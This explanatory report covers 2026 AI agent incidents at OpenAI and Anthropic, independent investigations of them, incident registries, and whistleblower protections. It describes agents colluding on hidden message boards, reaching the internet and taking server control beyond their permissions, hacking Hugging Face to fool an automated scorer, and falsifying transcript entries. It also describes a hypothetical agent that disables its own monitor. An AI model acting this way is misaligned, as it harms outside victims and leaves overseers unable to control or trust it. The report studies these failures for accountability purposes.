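Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using such a board, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the faults it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

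OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time. The report is unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it, but OpenAI chose what to include and was the only party able to check most of it. The report contains little about who made the decision on 27 June or what they knew. OpenAI was still reviewing its response process separately.

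Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report less technical than the post-mortem Hugging Face had released on 29 July, which contained code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report did not include code, the prompt that researchers had given the agents, or the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August.

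*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to hack another company. The dates support this, because by the time of the break-in OpenAI had already dealt with a compromised server and reported the fault to the software's maker, and the public had heard about neither.

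### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood published a 91-page paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

The investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and arrived the same evening. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. OpenAI set the period they could investigate as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. Of the seven questions they had to answer, six resembled questions METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

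METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed it because a single transcript could run to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Nothing suggests that this skewed the findings, but the investigators warn that their AI assistants had much worse judgment than human researchers and that the assistants' work was hard to check. OpenAI's safety filters hindered the investigators, as commercial filters had hindered Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave them a version without the filters.

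The repeat visits gave the investigators better evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, covering most of the agents that had used the main message board. The investigators checked this coverage by tracing a random sample of messages back to the agents that had written them. They expanded and revised their report substantially as a result. If they had published after the two days originally planned, their account would have relied on a sample OpenAI had chosen.

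#### What the investigators found

Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers within hours of finding each other, but mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. These findings changed the accepted explanation of the attack. OpenAI's first statement had said that its models were looking for a solution to the evaluation problem, and news reports had said that they wanted to steal the answers.

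These agents already had the answers and were trying to deceive the system that graded them, so hiding the answers better may not prevent a repeat. Some of them also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

#### What they could not check

The investigators couldn't run the internal model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly for its own researchers too. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. The data they received was missing a small share of the agents' messages and actions.

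Agents may also have altered some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any way that mattered, but they can't rule it out.

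OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say in their redaction statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report marks a removal.

#### Whether the terms were too narrow

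Three investigators spent six days on an incident involving more than a thousand agents, and the terms of their investigation excluded the events that reflected worst on OpenAI. They could not examine the message boards of May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the safeguards that failed, or the company's response. Nor could they ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Their account of the agents' actions is independent, but OpenAI is the only source for what its staff did.

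The investigators state these limits plainly, and their title begins with "Brief". They also defend the exercise, praising OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still running and calling the arrangement "an excellent precedent".

Both views can be right. The investigation was far better than none, and OpenAI gave more each time the investigators asked. But other developers can also learn from the precedent how little they can offer. The investigators, who needed to be invited back, admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and readers have no reason to doubt them on the seven questions, though the wording reflects that worry.

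### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

In late July, while arranging the work at OpenAI, METR published a plan for handling such incidents routinely. Under the plan, developers would log every case in which an agent seriously violates its developer's or user's intentions, and would investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly, somewhat like air accident investigators.

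According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would also test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to find out whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour by rewarding it, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause or only block this one route.

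A full investigation requires much more access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. Investigators would run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally they would also retrain the models without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

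The plan is weak if the developer decides which logged incidents are serious enough to investigate, because it can leave out the embarrassing ones. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff looked at an early form of the agents' behaviour and let the test continue. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, so a developer would have many to choose from. An outside investigator would need to see the whole log, including the cases the company had judged minor.

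#### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's cases show why a quick account of the facts isn't enough. The company published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week after beginning its review. Claude had been doing hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. It was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

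The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything. Without the review they might never have known.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It now said that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) focused mainly on the fourth case in the new disclosure, but the revised explanation is at least as important.

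Experiments had prompted the change of view. Staff restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The most reassuring fact in the July account was that the newest model had stopped, but when staff restarted that model too, it carried on in most attempts, so the original stop had probably been luck.

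Anthropic found no single root cause in the training. It deserves credit for publishing the correction and the full Mythos 5 transcript, which lets others test its interpretation. But the company wrote both explanations, and a reader in August had no way to know that the first would be corrected. Its agreement with METR for an independent investigation is much closer to METR's proposal than OpenAI's terms were. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

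On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the institute, an outside tester, held the records, the public did not have to wait for Anthropic to disclose the incident.

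### What incident registries can collect

Two databases collect incidents in one place, where readers can compare them across companies. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, usually as links to news articles. Editors check them and group reports about the same event under one entry. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on automation. Its software scans news worldwide, picks out articles about harm or potential harm from AI, and groups those about the same event.

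Both methods work well for harm that people can see, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match or a fake video of a politician. The victims complain, a journalist writes about it, and an editor can compare versions across several articles. The registries are open to anyone, and entries stay available after news coverage ends.

Registries built on press reports work badly for events inside a developer. Such a registry could have listed the Hugging Face break-in on 16 July, with the culprit unknown, but not the message boards of May or the compromised server of early July, because no journalist knew about them. Anthropic's January case would have been missing until September. Near misses are the most likely to be left out, because outsiders seldom notice them.

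The dates in such a registry can also mislead. The public learned of every case in the table in July or later, which looks like a sudden outbreak, but at least three of them (the January case, the earliest of Anthropic's other three, and the Australian one) happened in the first half of the year. Part of the apparent surge came from companies starting to look for such cases.

A registry also can't show how common a problem is, because it counts failures but not attempts. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. After the fourth case, the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. These figures come from Anthropic itself, and its first search missed a case, but nobody could have calculated them from news articles.

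Developers could fill some of these gaps by sending the registries their own dated reports, along with the number of runs they searched. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. Other companies would have to use similar criteria before anyone could compare the results, because otherwise the developer that searches hardest would have the longest list of incidents.

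## Whistleblower channels and the legal protection behind them

If a developer keeps an incident to itself, the incident stays out of every registry unless an insider reports it. Insiders can use a whistleblower channel, such as a company hotline, a government office or an outside organisation that supports them. Their risk in doing so depends on who they are, what they report and whom they tell.

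In another version of the Northmoor example, the engineer who found the gap in the logs on 13 March told her manager, who called it a configuration error. Northmoor, the invented developer whose coding agent turned off its own monitor, never told the authorities. The engineer is an employee in California, and the company is large enough for the state's strictest rules to apply. She fears that the next agent to turn off its monitor will have access to something more dangerous.

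### Taking advice

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in 2024 and hosted by a German whistleblower organisation, would tell her to see her own lawyer before going further. Northmoor's lawyers can't advise her, because they have to act in the company's interest. According to the checklist in AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), she should first check her confidentiality agreement, her employment contract, any terms that would let Northmoor take back her shares, and how the company treated people who raised concerns before her.

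AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most insiders start inside the company, so internal reporters would make up most of these cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than going straight to the government. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had first tried to raise the matter internally.

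The engineer may also doubt her own judgement. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask questions of independent experts, whom the insider and AIWI choose together. Without naming Northmoor or revealing anything confidential, she could ask how serious it is that an agent can edit its monitor's settings. But some dangers are hard to describe without confidential details, which limits how useful the experts' answers can be.

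AIWI also refers insiders to lawyers who work for free and helps them get grants for their legal defence, but leaves the decision to report to them. It publishes assessments of company policies and a database of 22 whistleblowing cases at frontier AI companies, 16 of them anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* says that AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous cases in the year to February 2026, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. Because AIWI selected the cases, the comparison is weak evidence of how fast such disclosures are growing.

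Psst, another nonprofit, accepts reports through an encrypted "digital safe" where AI workers in any country can leave an account of their concerns and supporting documents, according to Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*, which retells a Rest of World article. Psst is building a network of trusted intermediaries to judge whether a report is credible without exposing the whistleblower. It can then pass the report to a regulator, academic researchers or a public interest group, depending on the report's subject and seriousness. The public learns of the report only if one of those recipients or the whistleblower publishes it.

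### Choosing whom to tell

| Route | Anonymity | Expertise | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | None | Probably knows the system well | Up to the company |
| Company hotline | Large developers must offer it, but may guess who wrote the report | The company's own specialists, if the hotline consults them | Up to the company |
| Board | Depends on the channel that passes the report on | May need specialist advice | Can press for it, but need not |
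| California's attorney general | SB 53 guarantees none | Needs outside specialists | Yearly combined figures from 2027 |
| AIWI or Psst | Both offer anonymous contact | Lawyers and independent experts | General research (AIWI); up to the recipients (Psst) |
| Press | Depends on the journalist's promise and on how few people knew the facts | Varies | Likely, if the story stands up |

The engineer's talk with her manager may already count as a protected report, since California's law covers reports to a person with authority over the employee. The hotline is the obvious next step if she trusts the people who run it, but many AI workers don't. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, and a former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if someone took the training on internal reporting.

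If Northmoor had also misled its investors about safety, she could go to the SEC, which pays for useful information. A danger to the public isn't necessarily a fraud on investors, however, so this route may not be open to her. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) puts the awards at 10 to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million, so a $5 million penalty would bring her between $500,000 and $1.5 million. But the SEC paid out only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, far less than in earlier years. To be protected by the programme's anti-retaliation rules, she would have to report to the SEC itself, because the Supreme Court has ruled that they don't cover people who report only to their employer.

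The press can tell the public, which no other recipient reliably does. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who had worked on Edward Snowden's leaked intelligence documents, says that whistleblowers usually come to the media as a last resort. Almost all have already raised the matter informally, often more than once, and then tried an official channel. Going to the press is also the riskiest choice legally, since SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

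### Proving it without taking too much

A report backed by documents is much harder to dismiss than one person's word, and Psst encourages insiders to submit emails, test results and meeting notes. But copying Northmoor's logs to a personal computer could breach the engineer's contract and give the company a reason to fire her unrelated to her warning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers in October for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

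She may not need to copy anything. She could write a dated note of when the monitor stopped, how many files the agent changed, which system holds the file histories and who else saw them. An investigator with legal powers could then ask Northmoor for the originals, and the company would find it hard to deny they exist. This works less well for a journalist, who can't compel anyone to hand over records.

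The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants her immunity if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect her if what Northmoor did was dangerous but legal, and most state whistleblower laws have the same gap.

### What California's law protects

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) has published *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a detailed analysis of the law's protections. It appears to be the guest commentary that AIWI lists under the names of its founder, Karl Koch, and Abra Ganz of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Koch and Ganz both campaign for stronger laws and have written much of the detailed criticism in this field. Their points about SB 53 mostly concern its wording, which anyone can check.

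Any employee can report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself, to a government agency or to someone in the company with the power to investigate it. Developers break SB 53 if they fail to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers also break it if they don't follow their own safety frameworks or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so staff can now safely tell the authorities that a company's published safety claims are untrue.

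If Northmoor had to report the March incident, its deadline was 28 March, and the engineer can complain to the state once that date has passed. But it is unclear whether Northmoor had to report it. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Northmoor's agent certainly got round its monitor, but perhaps only to make the tests run faster. The law protects the engineer if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, even if she turns out to be wrong.

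An employee who can't point to a breach has to rely on a narrower rule, which lets "covered employees" report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody yet knows how many people this covers. It could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, depending on how broadly the definition is read. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

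A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, a model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. This definition excludes a huge cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, and hundreds of deaths that happen separately. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

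The threshold is particularly awkward for someone with an early warning. The Northmoor engineer knows that an agent worked unrecorded for 11 hours with access to training code. She can't know whether the next such event could injure 40 people or 60, so a cautious lawyer might tell her she can't be sure she's protected.

#### Who is left out

SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. Developers often hire contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses or to run safety tests. METR's six staff at Anthropic see much of what an employee sees, but the law wouldn't help them if someone punished them for going to the attorney general. Anthropic's agreement with METR may give them other protection.

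In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under the law, and only OpenAI as a large one. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use in training, so staff at other companies couldn't tell from public information whether the law covered their employer.

The law leaves gaps even for covered employees. They can report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority, but not to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. The law doesn't require the attorney general's channel to keep their names confidential, and it doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify someone who used its anonymous hotline. An employee can use that hotline in good faith and still lack protection from retaliation, which requires the stricter standard of "reasonable cause to believe".

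California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because the employee can win damages and a court order, and the law shifts the burden of proof towards the employer. But the employee has to bring the case, probably after losing her job.

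### Protection in Europe and in Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, which AIWI says include breaches of the AI Act. The directive goes further than SB 53 by covering contractors, as well as relatives who might suffer for someone else's report, and by protecting people who go public if official channels fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

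Transformer reports that the EU also launched a tool in late 2025 that lets AI workers report concerns securely. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, runs the tool. Because the office specialises in AI, it is better placed than most recipients to understand a technical warning. However, the directive may not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no EU law, and the Northmoor engineer in California would be relying mainly on American law if her employer dismissed her.

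The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as must-pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Act was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

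The Act would suit the engineer much better than SB 53. She could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe. The Act offers no reward, but it would stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration, where the public wouldn't hear about them.

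Even this standard may not cover every risk. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that risks from AI persuasion might not clearly count as a danger to public health.

Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a rival proposal, the Great American AI Act, which two members of the House released as a draft in June 2026. The draft contains its own whistleblower protections but would override state rules on AI development for three years. Depending on the final wording, it could remove protections provided by SB 53 and the similar whistleblower provisions in Illinois.

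The Information reported that several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets could get out. Anthropic did, however, publicly support SB 53. A law that protects only confidential reports to an authority largely addresses the concern about trade secrets, since the authority can keep them confidential.

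### Waiting for an answer

Once the engineer has used Northmoor's hotline, SB 53 entitles her to monthly updates on the investigation. The company must also brief its board every quarter on the reports it has received and its response to them. The outcome is less clear if she goes to the attorney general instead. LawAI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

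Company policies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI expanded its policy from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026, and now says it will acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it checks on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. Under the new policy, AI safety concerns, such as breaches of OpenAI's safety framework, are a separate category and go to subject experts and senior leaders. The compliance team now coordinates the process, which the legal team previously ran.

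AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's old policy and made 13 recommendations. It judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI says it was already revising the policy when it received the review, so the review can't be given full credit for the changes.

OpenAI's policy has other gaps. It includes no right of appeal, and it doesn't establish that its promises against retaliation are legally enforceable beyond what the law already provides. Outside the EU appendix, it doesn't require the company to get a reporter's consent before sharing information that could identify them. AIWI also found no commitment to the monthly updates and quarterly board briefings that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may do all of these things in practice, but an employee deciding whether to use the channel can't tell from the policy.

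### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI and more than 35 signatories have asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Their campaign sets out three levels of disclosure. At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in full. At Level 2, it provides evidence of how the system works in practice, such as figures on the reports received and their outcomes.

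One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. Withholding the name may be good tactics, but it deprives the company's staff of information they would want before trusting its hotline.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in 2024. Anthropic has since published one, but it covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than misconduct in general. Meta has published a harassment policy and told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks. Google's public code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns, but Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy.

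The institute's AI Safety Index scores the quality of these policies on 29 criteria, each from 0 to 10. Most of the criteria come from international standards and the EU directive, and the rest concern AI, such as whether staff can safely report a company for deceiving its evaluators. A company gets zero on any criterion for which the institute finds no information.

| Company | Published whistleblowing policy | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
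|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For its Responsible Scaling Policy | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Harassment policy only | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No | Not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The order of the top three companies means little. The institute averages the criteria within five groups and then averages the groups, so each of the four AI-specific criteria counts twice as much as each of the eight on reporting channels. If all 29 criteria counted equally, the three would score within 0.1 points of each other, and Google would be first.

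Google earned its score mainly by answering the institute's survey, and outsiders can't read the policy behind those answers. In an interview with Fortune (2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, nevertheless cited Google's openness about its policy as an improvement. Describing the policy to the institute is better than saying nothing, but a lawyer advising a Google engineer would want to read the policy itself.

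Careful readers also disagree about the same policy. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy lacked a separate process for complaints about senior leaders, while the institute gave OpenAI full marks for having one. The institute could also draw on OpenAI's survey answers, which may explain the difference. This uncertainty would be a problem for anyone with a complaint about an executive.

### What a channel could publish

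A company can show a good deal about how well its channel works without disclosing any report. AIWI suggests publishing figures such as the number of reports received and resolved, the share that were anonymous, and how many people who made reports later left the company. The table uses invented figures to show what Northmoor might publish for one year.

| Figure | Northmoor's entry | How it could mislead |
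|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 40 | A low number may mean that staff don't trust the channel |
| Acknowledged within seven days | 36 of 40 (90%) | An automatic reply would count |
| Median time to a final answer | 41 days | Leaves out the ten cases still open |
| Upheld | 12 of 30 closed cases (40%) | Northmoor decides what "upheld" means |
| Anonymous | 22 of 40 (55%) | May show easy access to anonymity, or fear |
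| Named reporters who left within a year | 5 of 18 (28%) | Some would have left anyway |

The twelve upheld cases are 40% of those Northmoor closed but only 30% of those it received, so the company could make the share upheld look worse or better by switching between the two totals. A company should state which total it uses and use the same one every year so that the figures are comparable.

The number of internal reports at a company is easy to misread. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that reporting prevents fines, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. But it is a good reason not to treat a high count as a sign of trouble or a count of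 zero as good news.

Publishing small counts of whistleblower reports can reveal who made them. If Northmoor said that 37 of its 40 reports concerned pay, harassment or expenses, readers could work out that three were about something else, possibly AI safety, and colleagues might guess who had written them. Hiding only the small category wouldn't help, because anyone could subtract the others from the total. Northmoor could combine several years, merge categories, or let an outside body publish a total for several companies. The last option protects people best, but readers couldn't tell which company was ignoring its staff.

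Companies elsewhere already publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so, mostly in their annual reports. The Department of Justice (2026), which oversees the FBI, similarly reported to the president on the status of FBI employees' complaints of reprisal during 2025.

No major AI company does this, according to AIWI, and all nine companies in the summer 2026 index scored zero for measuring how well their channels work. Large developers should already have the data, since SB 53 requires them to report to their boards every quarter. From January 2027, the law also requires California's attorney general to produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It won't include reports made only through a company's own hotline.

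## What insiders have disclosed and what followed

Insiders have told the public about frontier developers mostly through posts, essays and interviews, because the people who receive reports through official channels seldom publish. Some of what insiders have said can be checked against documents or other witnesses, but much of it is judgement or prediction.

### The exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to say that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, had refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

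Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then reported that company documents containing such terms bore his signature. OpenAI released former employees from the promise unless it bound both sides. The documents proved the central facts without anyone having to rely on Kokotajlo's word.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The signatories asked developers to drop agreements that ban criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked developers to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other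 routes have failed.

OpenAI's published policy and California's rule on anonymous hotlines have since met some of these requests, but the state's law still doesn't explicitly protect people who go public. The insiders who spoke out in autumn 2026 therefore took much the same risk as the letter's signatories.

### Two resignations

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly", which is a judgement, and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is a claim about his colleagues' beliefs that they could confirm or deny.

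Some people at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called Coxon correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger's timeframe ends several years later than Coxon's. A New York Times report carried by the Irish Times quotes an Anthropic employee telling colleagues, "It's what we've all been saying." According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

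These replies are good evidence that the fear is sincere but weak evidence that the forecast is right, because people who work together and see the same results can share the same mistakes. Hubinger added that current models are not an extinction threat, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Financial Express later attributed the 10% estimate to Anthropic, although Hubinger had called it his personal view.

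Hubinger's other admission is more useful. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". The AI Safety Index's reviewers had found no explicit strategy in public evidence, but they couldn't rule out an unpublished one, which Hubinger would probably know about.

Coxon did not report that Anthropic had broken any rules. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what racing would lead it to do later. In November he claimed that Anthropic planned to start recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, as early as 2027. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports this claim without confirmation from the company.

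Coxon's finances don't suggest an obvious motive for exaggerating. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so gave up a reason to promote the company. He still held shares in OpenAI and might have gained from damaging its rival, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. At Stanford in November he called those shares "blood money" and said he liked money. A few days later, after people had ridiculed him, he pledged their value to AI safety organisations. This made him look inconsistent, but it has little bearing on whether his colleagues hold the beliefs he attributed to them.

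Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed. Members of Congress, including Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, called for investigations. Coxon was only partly responsible for this response, because employees had been organising since the summer. He also said that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had shaken him shortly before he left, so an outside evaluation contributed to his disclosure.

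David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, had led the writing of the safety reports that the company published with its major launches. Outsiders use these reports, among other documents, to judge the company. He oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft OpenAI's safety framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

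Robinson's main examples were already public. One was the Hugging Face break-in. The Israeli newspaper Globes recounts another, in which a model in training got round limits on its internet access, and a monitor alerted staff but failed to stop the model automatically as it should have. He also cited Anthropic's admission that wrong settings had accidentally disabled some of its safeguards. He added an explanation for such incidents, which in his view are typical of an industry that works so fast and flexibly.

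OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding outside evaluation and real-time monitoring. That doesn't refute Robinson's account, since a company can take precautions and still be careless. An outside reader would most want to ask him whether the 12 launch reports contained errors or omissions, but Financial Express's summary of his essay mentions none.

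### Recorded interviews and unnamed sources

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded interviews with 22 people. The 12 it has published are all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high. Nanda and Kokotajlo, another interviewee, signed the 2024 letter.

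SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* reports that Palisade admits its sample of interviewees is unrepresentative. Palisade recruited through its own contacts, those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say, and safety staff are over-represented. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, founded Palisade. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

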